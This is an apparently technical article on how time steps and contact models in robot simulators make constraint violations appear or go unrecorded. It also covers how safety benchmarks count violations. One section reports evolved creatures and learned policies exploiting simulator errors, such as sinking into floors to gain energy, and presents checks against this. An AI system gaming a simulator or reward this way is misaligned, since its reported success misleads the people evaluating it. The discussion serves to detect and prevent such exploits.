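# Time steps in robot simulators and the constraint violations they cause or hide

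## Physics steps, decision intervals and three ways a limit is missed

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it would move under given forces. Engineers use simulators to test controllers before risking hardware. Reinforcement learning researchers depend on them even more, because their software agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, and this takes far more trials than most real robots could withstand.

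A robot simulator computes the robot's state (its positions and velocities) at one moment and then again a few milliseconds later, with no state in between. A real robot moves continuously and its limits apply at every moment, so an arm that must not touch a wall violates that limit even if the contact lasts only three milliseconds.

Researchers usually write a limit as a constraint function g(x), which turns the state x into one number. The robot respects the limit when g(x) ≤ 0 and violates it when g(x) is positive. For a cart that drives towards a wall, g can be the position of the bumper minus the position of the wall. The violation depth, meaning the largest positive value that g reaches, then comes out in metres. The requirement on the real cart is

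g(x(t)) ≤ 0 for all t.

A simulation can check whether a limit holds only at a finite number of times. Three easily confused settings determine when it checks and how reliable the computed states are at those times.

### The three step sizes

The *physics step* h is the time the simulator advances in one numerical update. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robot learning, describes h as "perhaps the single most important parameter that the user can adjust". Too large a step makes the simulation unstable, and too small a step wastes computing time. The *decision interval* T is the time between consecutive actions of the agent and usually spans several physics steps. The *check interval* is the time between consecutive evaluations of g.

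Training code runs the physics steps in a loop inside the decision loop. One example is the step function in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env*, part of a framework for training robots in Nvidia's simulator Isaac Sim. Each call processes the agent's action once, then repeatedly writes the action to the simulator, advances by one physics step and refreshes the stored state. The `decimation` setting fixes the number of repeats, and the code computes the agent's next observation only after the last one. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used this framework for four simulated robots, all with T = 20 ms. Three of them used four physics steps of 5 ms per decision, and the fourth used ten steps of 2 ms.

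The physics step and the agent's decision interval can differ because they serve different purposes. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), the simulator ran at 500 Hz for numerical stability, while the agent acted at 100 Hz, with each action repeated for five physics steps. The slower rate made learning more efficient and more robust.

Other packages have the same structure under different names, and `dt` means different things in different packages. In Isaac Lab, `sim.dt` is the physics step. In the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a standard set of test tasks, `dt` is the decision interval, which equals the engine's timestep multiplied by a setting named `frame_skip`. The developers recommend a `dt` between 10 and 100 ms because smaller values allow more precise movements but require more actions to reach a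 goal. In Genesis' *Simulator*, `dt` is an outer step that the setting `substeps` divides into shorter physics steps (sub-stepping), and commands enter only once per outer step. A paper that gives only "dt = 0.01 s" therefore doesn't specify the physics step h.

The framework described in mjlab's *Environment Configuration* follows Isaac Lab's naming. Its walking task has a timestep of 5 ms and a decimation of 4, which gives 1,000 decisions in a 20 s episode. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_env* adds another layer, making T the product of the timestep, the number of substeps and the number of *intermediate steps*. The substeps run inside the physics engine. The user's own code can run between intermediate steps, so a low-level controller can recompute its command there. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.sapien_env* uses frequencies instead of durations.

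| Software | Physics step h | Physics steps per decision | Decision interval T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farama Foundation's Gymnasium | `timestep` | `frame_skip` | `dt` |
| Isaac Lab | `sim.dt` | `decimation` | `step_dt` |
| mjlab | `timestep` | `decimation` | `step_dt` |
| Genesis | `substep_dt` | `substeps` | `dt`, if the agent acts at every outer step |
| MushroomRL | `timestep` | `n_substeps` × `n_intermediate_steps` | `dt` |
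| ManiSkill | 1 / `sim_freq` | `sim_freq` / `control_freq` | 1 / `control_freq` |

The table has no column for the check interval because none of these packages has a setting for it. The interval depends on where the code runs the check. Isaac Orbit, the predecessor of Isaac Lab, tests whether an episode should end, and computes the reward, only after the loop over physics steps has finished. MushroomRL and ManiSkill do the same. In mjlab's walking task, the penalty for turning a joint past its limit is an ordinary reward term, which the framework evaluates once per environment step. The check interval therefore equals T by default. With four physics steps per decision, the code checks only one of the four states the simulator computes.

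A limit can be missed in three ways: the simulator computes the wrong motion, the agent reacts late because its last action is still in force, or the robot breaks the limit between two checks, so the violation goes unrecorded. We can quantify each with a cart that moves at a speed v of 1 m/s and brakes with a deceleration a of 5 m/s². Its exact stopping distance is v²/2a = 100 mm.

### Wrong motion

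The simplest rule for advancing a simulation is *explicit Euler*, which holds the current velocity and acceleration constant for one step of length h. A cart at position q with velocity v and acceleration a then has new velocity v′ = v + h·a and new position q′ = q + h·v. *Semi-implicit Euler* updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position, so q′ = q + h·v′. MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler, on the ground that the semi-implicit rule is strictly better and standard in physics simulation. The *Numerical Methods Primer* for DART, another physics engine, describes the semi-implicit order as DART's default too.

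Semi-implicit Euler still underestimates the stopping distance. With h = 20 ms, the braking cart loses 0.1 m/s per step, so its speeds after each step are 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0 m/s. The method multiplies each speed by 20 ms and adds the results, which gives 90 mm. Under constant braking, the true distance covered in one step is h times the average of the speeds at its start and end. Semi-implicit Euler uses the end speed, which is lower than the average by ah/2, so each step falls short by ah²/2. Stopping takes v/(ah) steps, so the total shortfall is **vh/2**. This is 10 mm at h = 20 ms and 0.5 mm at h = 1 ms, where the simulated cart stops after 99.5 mm.

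With a wall at 95 mm, the cart in the coarse simulation stops 5 mm short of it every time, so no collision is recorded. The real cart hits the wall at about 0.22 m/s. Any physics step above 10 ms gives the wrong result here.

Explicit Euler instead overstates the braking distance, because it uses the speed at the start of each step. At h = 20 ms it gives 110 mm, and would report a collision with a wall at 105 mm that the real cart never reaches. This error is less dangerous, though an agent trained on it learns to brake earlier than necessary. Both methods' errors change sign when the cart speeds up. Semi-implicit Euler overstates the distance covered in accelerating from rest to v by the same vh/2, so a whole move from rest to rest comes out at the right length. Someone who validates a simulator by comparing only start and end points could therefore miss that the simulated cart brakes in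 too short a distance.

Changing the integrator does not necessarily help. MuJoCo's single-step integrators all update the position with the new velocity, so under a constant braking force they all give a braking distance of 90 mm. Its fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which samples the motion several times within a step, would give 100 mm. The newest option, the "discrete" integrator of September 2026, keeps stiff springs and position controllers stable at steps far beyond the usual limit (roughly 2 divided by the highest natural frequency in the model). This improves stability, but a stable simulation can still underestimate the braking distance by 10 mm, and that error is harder to notice than instability, which makes the robot fly apart on the screen.

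Most learned controllers output a target position for each joint rather than a braking force, and a low-level controller pulls the joint there with a spring-like gain K_P and a damping gain K_D. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026) shows that, to first order in the time step h, the simulated joint behaves like a real one whose damping is smaller by h·K_P and whose inertia is smaller by h·K_D. With K_P = 100 N·m/rad and K_D = 2 N·m·s/rad, a 5 ms step removes a quarter of the damping and a 1 ms step removes a twentieth. If the joint has little damping to begin with, it swings further past its target in simulation than in reality. A coarse step therefore exaggerates the violation here, whereas it concealed one for the cart.

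*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists the type of integrator and the step size among the causes of the gap between simulated and real robots, because they affect stability and energy conservation. It treats contact resolution as a separate source of error. Bodies in a physics engine can also sink into each other, a violation that the integrator alone does not explain.

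### A late reaction

Even if the simulator were perfect, the agent would act only every T seconds, and its last action would stay in force between decisions. Control engineers call this a *zero-order hold*. In the notation of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent reads the state x_k at time t_k and chooses u_k, and the robot applies u(t) = u_k until t_(k+1). The value held constant may be a motor torque or a joint target. If it is a joint target, as in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, the low-level controller keeps adjusting the torque at a faster rate, but still to reach the old target.

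Now let the cart approach the wall under a rule that sounds safe: keep accelerating as long as there is still room to stop. At some decision the remaining distance is exactly v²/2a. There is just enough room, so the agent chooses to accelerate at a once more, and the hold keeps that choice in force for the whole of T. During this interval the cart covers

vT + aT²/2

and reaches the speed v + aT. Then it brakes as hard as it can, over a distance of

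(v + aT)²/2a = v²/2a + vT + aT²/2.

The sum exceeds the available room by **2vT + aT²**. With v = 1 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and T = 20 ms, the overshoot is 42 mm and the cart hits the wall at about 0.65 m/s. At T = 1 ms, the overshoot is about 2 mm. The factor of 2 arises because the cart travels about vT before it starts braking, and the speed it gains in that time adds about the same amount to its braking distance. If the cart had coasted for one interval instead of accelerating, the overshoot would be vT, or 20 mm.

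These intervals are common. Park, Kim and Kim (2021) note in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* that standard MuJoCo tasks use decision intervals from 8 to 50 ms. At 50 ms, the cart would overshoot by 112.5 mm, which is more than its stopping distance.

The formula describes the worst case for an agent that considers only the present state. An agent that predicts where the cart will be at the next decision, and checks whether it could still stop from there, brakes one interval earlier and does not overshoot. This works for foreseeable motion, but if a person steps in front of the cart just after a decision, the agent cannot respond until the next one. Park and colleagues raise the same objection to methods in which the agent chooses both an action and how many times to repeat it, since nothing can interrupt the repetition when something unexpected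 happens.

### A violation between checks

An *excursion between samples* is a violation that begins and ends between two consecutive checks, so neither check detects it. It matters most for limits that exist only as rules, such as a line on the floor that the cart must not cross, because crossing the line does not change the cart's later motion as hitting a wall would.

Such an excursion is at most **aT²/8** deep if the checks coincide with the decisions, so that the check interval is T, and the acceleration never exceeds a in either direction. At the deepest point the cart is momentarily at rest, and the nearer of the two checks is at most T/2 away in time. The cart can move at most a(T/2)²/2 = aT²/8 between that point and the nearer check, and it is on the permitted side at both checks, so it cannot have gone any deeper. A cart reaches this bound if it crosses the line just after a check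 at speed aT/2, under a constant acceleration a back towards the permitted side.

For T = 20 ms that is 0.25 mm, which rarely matters, but at 100 ms it is 6.25 mm. Speed limits are easier to violate between checks because speed can change faster than position. If a low-level controller reverses the acceleration halfway between two checks, the speed can exceed its limit by aT/2 undetected, which is 0.05 m/s at 20 ms.

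The bound assumes that the cart has to come back the way it went, but it can leave a thin obstacle on the far side. The cart moves a distance vT between checks, so it can cross an obstacle of width w undetected whenever **vT > w**. For a robot of some length, w is the width of the obstacle plus the length of the robot along the direction of travel. At 1 m/s and 20 ms, the checked positions are 20 mm apart, so a point on the robot that crosses a forbidden strip 10 mm wide goes unrecorded in half of all passes if the timing is random. The same arithmetic, with h in place of T, determines whether a physics engine detects a collision at all. DART's primer lists missed collisions of fast bodies, or tunnelling, among the results of a large timestep.

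| Step or interval | Braking distance understated, vh/2 | Late reaction, 2vT + aT² | Hidden excursion, aT²/8 | Obstacle width that the cart can jump, vT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.5 mm | 2.0 mm | under 0.001 mm | 1 mm |
| 5 ms | 2.5 mm | 10.1 mm | 0.016 mm | 5 mm |
| 20 ms | 10 mm | 42 mm | 0.25 mm | 20 mm |
| 100 ms | 50 mm | 250 mm | 6.25 mm | 100 mm |

For this cart, the late reaction is by far the largest error. It is also hard to overlook, because a cart that crosses a line at 0.65 m/s takes 130 ms to stop, and at T = 20 ms at least six checks fall within that time. The violations that go unrecorded are shallow or occur at thin obstacles.

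### What each remedy changes

Smaller physics steps correct only the simulated motion. When the decision interval T and the physics step h are both 20 ms, the late-braking cart passes the wall's position by 32 mm. The true overshoot is 42 mm, but the simulator computes a braking distance that is 10 mm too short. If h is cut to 1 ms and the agent is left unchanged, the overshoot rises to 41.5 mm, which is closer to the true value.

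*PhySA* (2026), a study of walking humanoids, compared two simulation set-ups. The standard one, in MuJoCo, had a nominal step of 15 ms, which the engine divided into five substeps. The researchers then retrained with a step of 1/60 s, about 16.7 ms, and kept the number of decisions per simulated second the same. The nominal steps are nearly equal, but without the five substeps, brief spikes from contacts were not smoothed and dominated the measured joint accelerations. Checking a limit on joint acceleration would therefore have given very different results in the two set-ups. Where smaller steps would take too much computation, *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* proposes adding h·K_P to the simulated damping and h·K_D to the simulated inertia for joint controllers, so that the coarse simulation behaves like the real joint.

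More frequent checks reveal violations but do not change the motion. A cart that overshoots by 42 mm still does so when it is checked a thousand times per second. The extra checks can help the next agent if training penalises the violations they find. MushroomRL lets the user run code after every intermediate step, and ManiSkill after every physics step. On a graphics processor, however, ManiSkill fetches the full state only after the loop ends, so a finer check has to fetch it itself. Checks cannot be more frequent than once per physics step h unless they interpolate between states.

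More frequent control reduces the delay in reacting, and the agent's rate can change without altering the physics. *Tune to Learn* (2026) compared policies at 10, 20, 50 and 100 Hz while the rates of the simulation and of the real robot's controller stayed fixed. But making T as small as the hardware allows can make learning harder. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) studied methods that estimate, for each action, the total reward to expect after taking it. An action that lasts only a moment hardly affects that total. They proved that the differences between actions shrink in proportion to the interval, until the neural network's errors obscure them, and standard methods collapsed at small intervals in their experiments. Park and colleagues found a parallel problem in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour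 directly. In a random environment, the variance of the estimated adjustment has a lower bound that doubles each time the interval halves.

Both groups also proposed fixes. Tallec and colleagues rescale the differences in value between actions so that they don't vanish at small intervals. In Park and colleagues' method, the agent chooses an action and a region of states, and repeats the action only while the robot stays inside that region. The agent therefore makes few decisions while the robot's state changes little, but can respond as soon as a disturbance pushes the robot out of the region.

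The alternative is a safety margin that covers whatever can happen before the next decision. If the cart starts to brake while it still has 2vT + aT² more room than it needs, the late reaction uses up the margin and the bumper stops at the wall. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to drones that carry a load together. The agent decides at discrete times, and a faster low-level controller tracks its decisions. The paper proves that the original limits hold at all times if the agent respects tighter ones. The proof relies on a bound e on the tracking error and a bound L on how fast the constraint function g changes with the observation. A deviation of at most e can raise g by at most L·e, so a margin of that size is enough.

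The guarantees in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* rest on barrier functions, which stay non-negative on the safe set. The guarantees apply to the sampled states and extend to the time between samples if the control rate is "sufficiently fast". For the cart, this means the agent has to decide at least every 4.9 ms if it has a 10 mm margin. At the usual interval of 20 ms, it has to leave 42 mm of floor unused.

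## Contacts in a physics engine: objects that sink into or pass through each other

So far the wall in front of the cart has been only a position that the code compares with the bumper's. In a physics engine the wall is also a body that pushes back, but most engines let the cart and wall overlap slightly and then push them apart. The depth of the overlap depends on the physics step h and on the contact stiffness the user sets.

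### One physics step with contact

MuJoCo's manual divides a physics step into 26 stages, only a few of which concern contact. The engine computes where every body is and lists the pairs of shapes that touch or overlap. Each pair has a signed distance, which is negative when the shapes overlap. The engine then turns each contact into a constraint on the two bodies' relative motion, and a solver searches for contact forces that satisfy all the constraints together. Finally, the integrator uses the resulting accelerations to advance velocities and positions by one time step, h.

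Even with a perfect solver, this order lets the cart sink into the wall. Suppose the bumper is 0.1 mm from the wall at the start of a step. There is no overlap, so the engine adds no force and the cart moves freely for the whole step. At 1 m/s and h = 2 ms, it ends up 1.9 mm inside the wall. In general, the bumper can be up to vh deep before the wall pushes back. MuJoCo has a `margin` setting that turns on the contact force when the surfaces are a chosen distance apart, which prevents this if the margin is larger than vh.

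The solver adds its own error. In the classical description, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) summarises, the force at a contact drops to zero as soon as the bodies separate. With friction, finding forces that satisfy this condition exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so engines approximate them. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), early engines such as ODE, Bullet and PhysX served mainly animation and games, where plausible-looking motion mattered more than accurate contact.

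The common robot benchmarks run on PhysX, the engine inside Isaac Sim, or on MuJoCo. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audits several of these benchmarks and explains how the two engines differ. PhysX treats contact as hard and pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed the user can set. MuJoCo treats contact as soft and spreads the correction over several steps. Neither guarantees that a step ends without overlap, although a research method called Rigid IPC does.

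### How deep a soft contact goes

A contact in MuJoCo behaves roughly like a damped spring that acts only while two bodies overlap. By default, the user describes the spring by a time constant τ (initially 20 ms), which is roughly how long the contact takes to undo an overlap, and a damping ratio (initially 1). A damping ratio of 1 is critical damping, at which a spring returns as fast as it can without oscillating. Other engines have adopted this convention. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* follows it, and Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* describes a fallback to the same 20 ms when the user enters a zero or negative stiffness or damping.

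Let the cart hit the wall at speed v with its motor off, and let the spring act at full strength. The depth r of the bumper in the wall then obeys

r″ + (2/τ)·r′ + r/τ² = 0,

with r = 0 and r′ = v at the moment of impact. The solution is r(t) = v·t·e^(−t/τ). Its rate of change, v·e^(−t/τ)·(1 − t/τ), reaches zero at t = τ, so the greatest depth is

**vτ/e ≈ 0.37·vτ**.

With the default contact time constant of 20 ms, the bumper of a cart moving at 1 m/s sinks 7.4 mm into the wall. The cart's mass doesn't affect this depth, because the engine scales the spring to the mass of whatever hits the wall.

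A user can make the wall harder by shortening τ, but the physics step sets a lower limit. According to the modelling chapter of MuJoCo's manual, τ should be at least 2h, because a stiffer spring can make the simulation unstable. The engine enforces this minimum unless the user turns off the `refsafe` flag. The smallest peak depth the formula allows is therefore 2vh/e.

| Physics step h | Shortest τ under the 2h rule | Peak depth at that τ (v = 1 m/s) | Peak depth at the default setting |
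|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 2 ms | 0.7 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 2 ms | 4 ms | 1.5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 5 ms | 10 ms | 3.7 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 ms | 20 ms | 7.4 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 20 ms | 40 ms | 14.7 mm | 14.7 mm |

Cutting the step from 10 ms to 1 ms does not change the values in the last column. A smaller step allows a harder contact, but the user still has to specify one.

The formula describes continuous motion. Peak depths in the stepped simulation vary around the formula's value because the depth at which the engine first detects the overlap depends on when contact begins within a time step. With semi-implicit Euler at h = 2 ms, the same equation gives peaks between 6.0 and 7.5 mm for τ = 20 ms. For τ = 4 ms, the damping cancels the cart's whole speed in one step, so the peak is the depth at first detection, anywhere from 0 to 2 mm.

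MuJoCo's new "discrete" integrator keeps contacts stable at any τ. With critical damping, the new threshold for replacing the user's τ is h, below which the original spring would bounce the bodies apart. The cart can still sink to a depth of vh before the first contact force acts.

A robot that leans on a wall overlaps it slightly for as long as it leans. For a contact of constant strength, MuJoCo's manual gives the resting depth as a(1 − d)τ² at critical damping. Here a is the acceleration the body would have without the wall, and the impedance d, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the constraint acts. If the cart's motor pushes with 5 m/s² and d = 0.9, the bumper rests 0.2 mm deep at τ = 20 ms and 0.008 mm deep at τ = 4 ms. A constraint function that measures the overlap would be positive throughout the contact.

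Some solvers also make the opposite error and hold sliding bodies apart. For one common simplification, the gap equals the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). With a 2 ms step, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, the bodies push on each other across a 1 mm gap. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, add that in MuJoCo the gap also grows with the contact's damping and does not vanish as the step shrinks. A simulated finger sliding along a table can therefore press on the table from slightly above it.

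### Passing through thin objects

An object moving at 1 m/s travels only 2 mm in a time step of h = 2 ms, so it seems unlikely to jump over an obstacle.

Soft contact raises the risk considerably. Engines usually push overlapping shapes apart along the shortest way out. Take an object of length L that is sinking into a wall of thickness w. Once its front is more than (L + w)/2 past the near face, the shortest way out is on the far side, and the contact force drives the object on through the wall. It gets that far if

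vτ/e > (L + w)/2.

At 1 m/s and τ = 20 ms, the condition holds whenever L + w is less than 14.7 mm. For example, a ball 8 mm across can pass through a 3 mm sheet, even though it moves only 2 mm per step and the engine detects the contact on the way in. Kurtz and Castro built a test scene around such objects. In it, a robot drops cutlery and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then empties the bin onto a dish rack made of thin wires. Fixed-step methods had problems with objects passing through each other and rattling.

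*Continuous collision detection* (CCD) checks the path between two positions as well as the positions themselves. The engine sweeps a shape from its old position to its new one, finds the moment of first contact, and either stops the motion there or divides the step at that point. The *integration parameters* documentation for the Rapier engine describes two settings for this. `max_ccd_substeps` limits the number of these sub-steps per timestep. Its default is 1, and 0 turns off all CCD, including the sweep of fast bodies against fixed ones. `min_ccd_dt` prevents sub-steps shorter than 1/6,000 s (about 0.17 ms). PhysX and Bullet also offer CCD as an option.

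MuJoCo's manual uses "CCD" to mean *convex*, not continuous, collision detection. This compares two shapes at a single instant, so raising `ccd_iterations` does not help prevent tunnelling.

Where an engine offers CCD, it detects the wall in time but does not make a soft wall stiffer, so the cart still sinks in. CCD also cannot enforce a limit that exists only as a rule, such as a forbidden strip on the floor, because the engine has no body there to test against.

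Objects also pass through each other in current benchmarks for reasons unrelated to speed. In the RoboLab benchmark, Zhou and colleagues flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes because an object kept moving with the gripper after the gripper had opened. They checked 20 of these and confirmed that in 10 the object had stuck to the gripper or passed through it. They had not yet fixed the cause.

### More sub-steps or more solver iterations

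Many contact solvers correct one constraint at a time. Each correction disturbs the neighbouring contacts, so the solver goes through the constraints again, and each pass is called an iteration. A user with spare computing time can run more iterations per step or take more, shorter steps.

*Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey and colleagues, 2019) compares two simulations that use similar amounts of computation. One takes a single step per video frame with n iterations, and the other divides the frame into n sub-steps with one iteration each. The hardest test was a hanging chain of 20 particles with 1 cm links and a weight at the bottom, at a mass ratio of 1 to 100,000. The largest error in the position of the chain's end was 322.1 m with 100 iterations and 3.2 m with 100 sub-steps. Even the smaller error is about 16 times the length of the chain.

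The distance a force moves a body within one step grows with the square of the step's length, so halving the step leaves the solver a quarter of the position error to correct. Velocity errors shrink only in proportion to the step, so Macklin and colleagues expect less benefit from shorter steps for strongly damped materials.

For a hanging cloth, the two methods took similar amounts of time per frame, 1.8 ms with 40 iterations and 2.4 ms with 40 sub-steps. A test with a chain of rigid bodies indicates that the extra time does not explain the difference in results. With 100 iterations, at 4 ms per frame, the joints visibly separated, and with 500 iterations, at 17 ms, the chain still stretched. With 100 sub-steps, it stayed stiff at 6 ms.

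For contact itself, the evidence is only visual, because Macklin and colleagues give no penetration depths for their test. They placed a heavy box on a stack of capsules. With one step and 100 iterations, the capsules sank deep into each other and the stack collapsed, but with 100 sub-steps it stood with little overlap. To save time, the engine searched for collisions only once per frame in both simulations, and the sub-steps reused the resulting list. Sub-stepping of this kind therefore refines the forces but not the collision detection. To avoid missing contacts that arise within a frame, the method predicts each body's path over the whole frame and adds contacts for anything that comes within a margin.

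According to the website of the two-dimensional physics engine Box2D (2024), smaller steps have long been known to work better than more iterations, because the approximations within a step improve as it gets shorter. But Macklin and colleagues called this result surprising.

Recent engines adjust the step automatically. Kurtz and Castro's CENIC computes each new state in two ways and uses the difference to estimate the error. If the estimate exceeds a tolerance, the engine discards the result and tries again with a shorter step. When a method's error grows with the square of the step, an estimate four times the tolerance halves the step. CENIC counts only errors in position, because an impact changes velocity so abruptly that counting velocity errors would require tiny steps at every contact. Leaving velocity out made contact-rich simulations more than ten times faster.

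Comparing two engines does not isolate the effect of the time step if they also model contact differently. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a drop test of the humanoid Atlas in which the engine Dojo kept the robot above the floor, while MuJoCo let it sink in by tens of millimetres. However, Dojo solves for hard contact and MuJoCo for soft. The survey calls the depth of a loaded contact "a chosen number, not a property of the engine".

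*Alloy* (2026) describes an engine that combines several solvers, such as one for rigid bodies and one for liquids. The engine derives the interval at which they exchange forces from the effective mass m at the contact and the contact's stiffness k. The interval may not exceed a constant times √(m/k). For a 0.1 kg object, the square root is 1 ms at a stiffness of 100,000 N/m and 10 ms at 1,000 N/m. An interval that suits a foam block can therefore be ten times too long for a steel block of the same mass.

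### When an agent profits from the error

Evolution and reinforcement learning both keep whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on its errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects such cases from researchers who evolve simulated creatures. Some creatures moved by sinking into the floor between two time steps. The simulator then pushed them out, which gave them energy that a real floor would not have supplied.

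A smaller time step should weaken this trick. If the floor acts as a spring of stiffness k, a foot arriving at speed v can sink to a depth of vh, where h is the time step, before any force opposes it. The spring then returns up to ½k(vh)² of energy that the creature never put in. Halving the time step cuts this maximum to a quarter.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often such errors determine the result for current robot policies. They recorded every 4 ms physics step while LingBot-VA, a model that predicts video and robot actions together, placed objects in containers in the RoboTwin benchmark. PhysX sometimes reported that a can was about 2 cm inside the wall of its basket when the two were not touching. The engine removed this false overlap in one step, and the can shot away at several metres per second.

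Sometimes a can was ejected and landed back in the basket, which the benchmark counted as a success. On five container tasks, 19 successful episodes contained an ejection. The researchers replayed each with the same actions but with a 1 m/s limit on how fast PhysX could push the object out, and 10 of the 19 failed. These successes look like luck rather than a learned strategy. Ejections hurt the policy's results more often than they helped, since 21 of the 40 failed episodes with an ejection succeeded in the replay. The overall success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. As a control, the researchers applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an ejection, and no outcome changed.

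A smaller time step would probably make this error worse, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. In their replays they varied the object's mass, the number of iterations and the contact settings, but not the step. The false overlap comes from a fixed threshold in the collision code, which gives wrong results for the small triangles of a thin wall at any step size. If the engine removes an overlap of depth d in one step of length h, the object leaves at a speed of d/h. The median overlap of 21.5 mm gives 5.4 m/s at 4 ms and would give 10.8 m/s at 2 ms. Macklin and colleagues had warned of this side effect of small steps and proposed a cap on the separation speed.

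More iterations did not help either. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 resting poses inside the basket, without a robot. PhysX ejected it in 91% of them at RoboTwin's settings and in 90% with more iterations, which also nearly doubled the typical exit speed from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s. Capping the separation speed at 0.1 m/s stopped the ejections. The lasting fix was a smaller threshold in the collision code. With that change, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, with no ejections.

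The same test shows a drawback of hard contacts. Starting from the same overlaps, MuJoCo threw the can in 5% of poses with its default time constant τ of 20 ms and in 42% with 8 ms. A shorter time constant reduces how far a moving body sinks in, but it pushes out a body that already overlaps another more violently. Such overlaps are common in practice. In the LIBERO benchmark, 650 of 2,000 stored starting states had objects sunk into the floor or the table by up to 37.7 mm. MuJoCo pushed them out before the policy acted, and the scores barely changed.

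*Physical AI* recommends a safeguard that takes little extra work: replay some successful runs with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discard behaviour that no longer succeeds. Changing only the time step is a weak test. It would expose the creatures that gained energy from the floor, but a policy that relies on sinking 7 mm into a wall would still pass, because the wall stays just as soft when τ is fixed. The timing of the change also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that changing a setting from the first physics step altered outcomes that no ejection had caused, so they made the change only 0.1 s before the first ejection.

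Designers can also remove the incentive during training. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that Nvidia's benchmark code for assembly tasks computes how deeply parts overlap and lowers the reward as the depth approaches a millimetre. Alloy instead monitors the simulation by adding up the work done across each contact between two solvers. If the total is out of proportion to the energy in the scene, it reruns the control period from the start with a smaller time step.

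### Penetration as a modelling choice

MuJoCo's developers argue that overlap is not always an error, because all real materials deform and the parts of a robot that touch things are often soft by design. An overlap between two rigid shapes can then represent compression. Soft contact also makes it possible to compute forces from motion. If a robot pushes against a perfectly rigid wall, nothing moves, so the force cannot be worked out from the motion. Methods that optimise a movement by working backwards from positions to forces need to be able to do this.

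The argument is sound when someone has matched the contact's softness to a material, but weaker for a default setting. A critically damped spring with time constant τ has a stiffness of m/τ², so at the default 20 ms, a wall has a stiffness of 2,500 N/m for a 1 kg body. Kurtz and Castro used 1,000 N/m for a scene they called soft and 100,000 N/m to approximate rigid objects, so the default is much closer to their soft scene. For a 0.1 kg body, the wall's stiffness drops to only 250 N/m, whereas a real wall's stiffness does not depend on the mass of the body touching it. MuJoCo's manual recommends entering stiffness and damping directly when fitting a contact to measurements.

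Papers seldom give the numbers needed to judge how deeply objects sink into each other. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* compares physics engines, but only two of the papers that introduced those engines report a penetration depth. The paper on Isaac Gym, Nvidia's earlier simulator for robot learning, does not contain the word "penetration". Isaac Lab's contact sensor reports force, duration and an average contact point, but not depth.

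"No penetration" can therefore mean that the robot never touched the wall, that it touched the wall but the overlap stayed below some tolerance, or that the overlap had gone by the time the code checked. Hard contacts make the last case more likely. When the cart hits the wall at 1 m/s with τ = 20 ms, it stays in the wall for about 80 ms, so a check every 20 ms cannot miss it. At the same speed with τ = 4 ms and h = 2 ms, the idealised contact lasts only four physics steps, or 8 ms. Code that checks for overlap once per 20 ms decision misses six out of ten such impacts.

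## Safety benchmarks: how the step size changes the recorded violations

A safety benchmark is a set of simulated tasks in which an agent receives reward for doing a job and a separate cost for breaking limits. Researchers use benchmarks to compare training methods, so a cost of 30 should mean the same thing in two papers. But in the common benchmarks, the cost is the number of decisions at which the agent breaks a limit, and the same motion contains more decisions when the decision interval T is shorter.

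### What the benchmarks count

OpenAI released the benchmark suite Safety Gym in 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its tasks. A robot simulated in MuJoCo drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box, and has to avoid dangerous things on the way. Some of these are solid, such as pillars and fragile vases. Others, called hazards, are circles on the floor with no body, so a robot can drive through them. By default, the cost c at each decision is 1 if the agent has done something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

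The *cost budget* d limits the expected sum of these costs over an episode of N decisions:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N] ≤ d.

Safety Gym lets the user choose the cost limit d. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for episodes of N = 1,000 steps, so an agent could violate the constraints in up to 2.5% of its decisions.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots and more kinds of limit, and kept the budget of 25. The cost is 1, for example, when a robot exceeds a speed limit or a finger joint leaves the range from −10° to 10°. In the Circle task, the formula adds one unit for every decision the robot spends outside the walls, so the cost of one crossing depends on T. The paper's text, however, describes a cost for crossing a wall outwards, which suggests one unit per crossing.

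Ray and colleagues note that users can configure the cost functions. One alternative to the 0/1 cost is a depth-based cost, which equals the constraint function g(x) while g is positive. It assigns a higher cost to a robot that drives through the middle of a hazard than to one that clips the edge. Contact costs depend on touch rather than depth. The Safety Gym wrapper in the software library ALF lists separate signals for touching a vase, displacing it, and the vase's speed.

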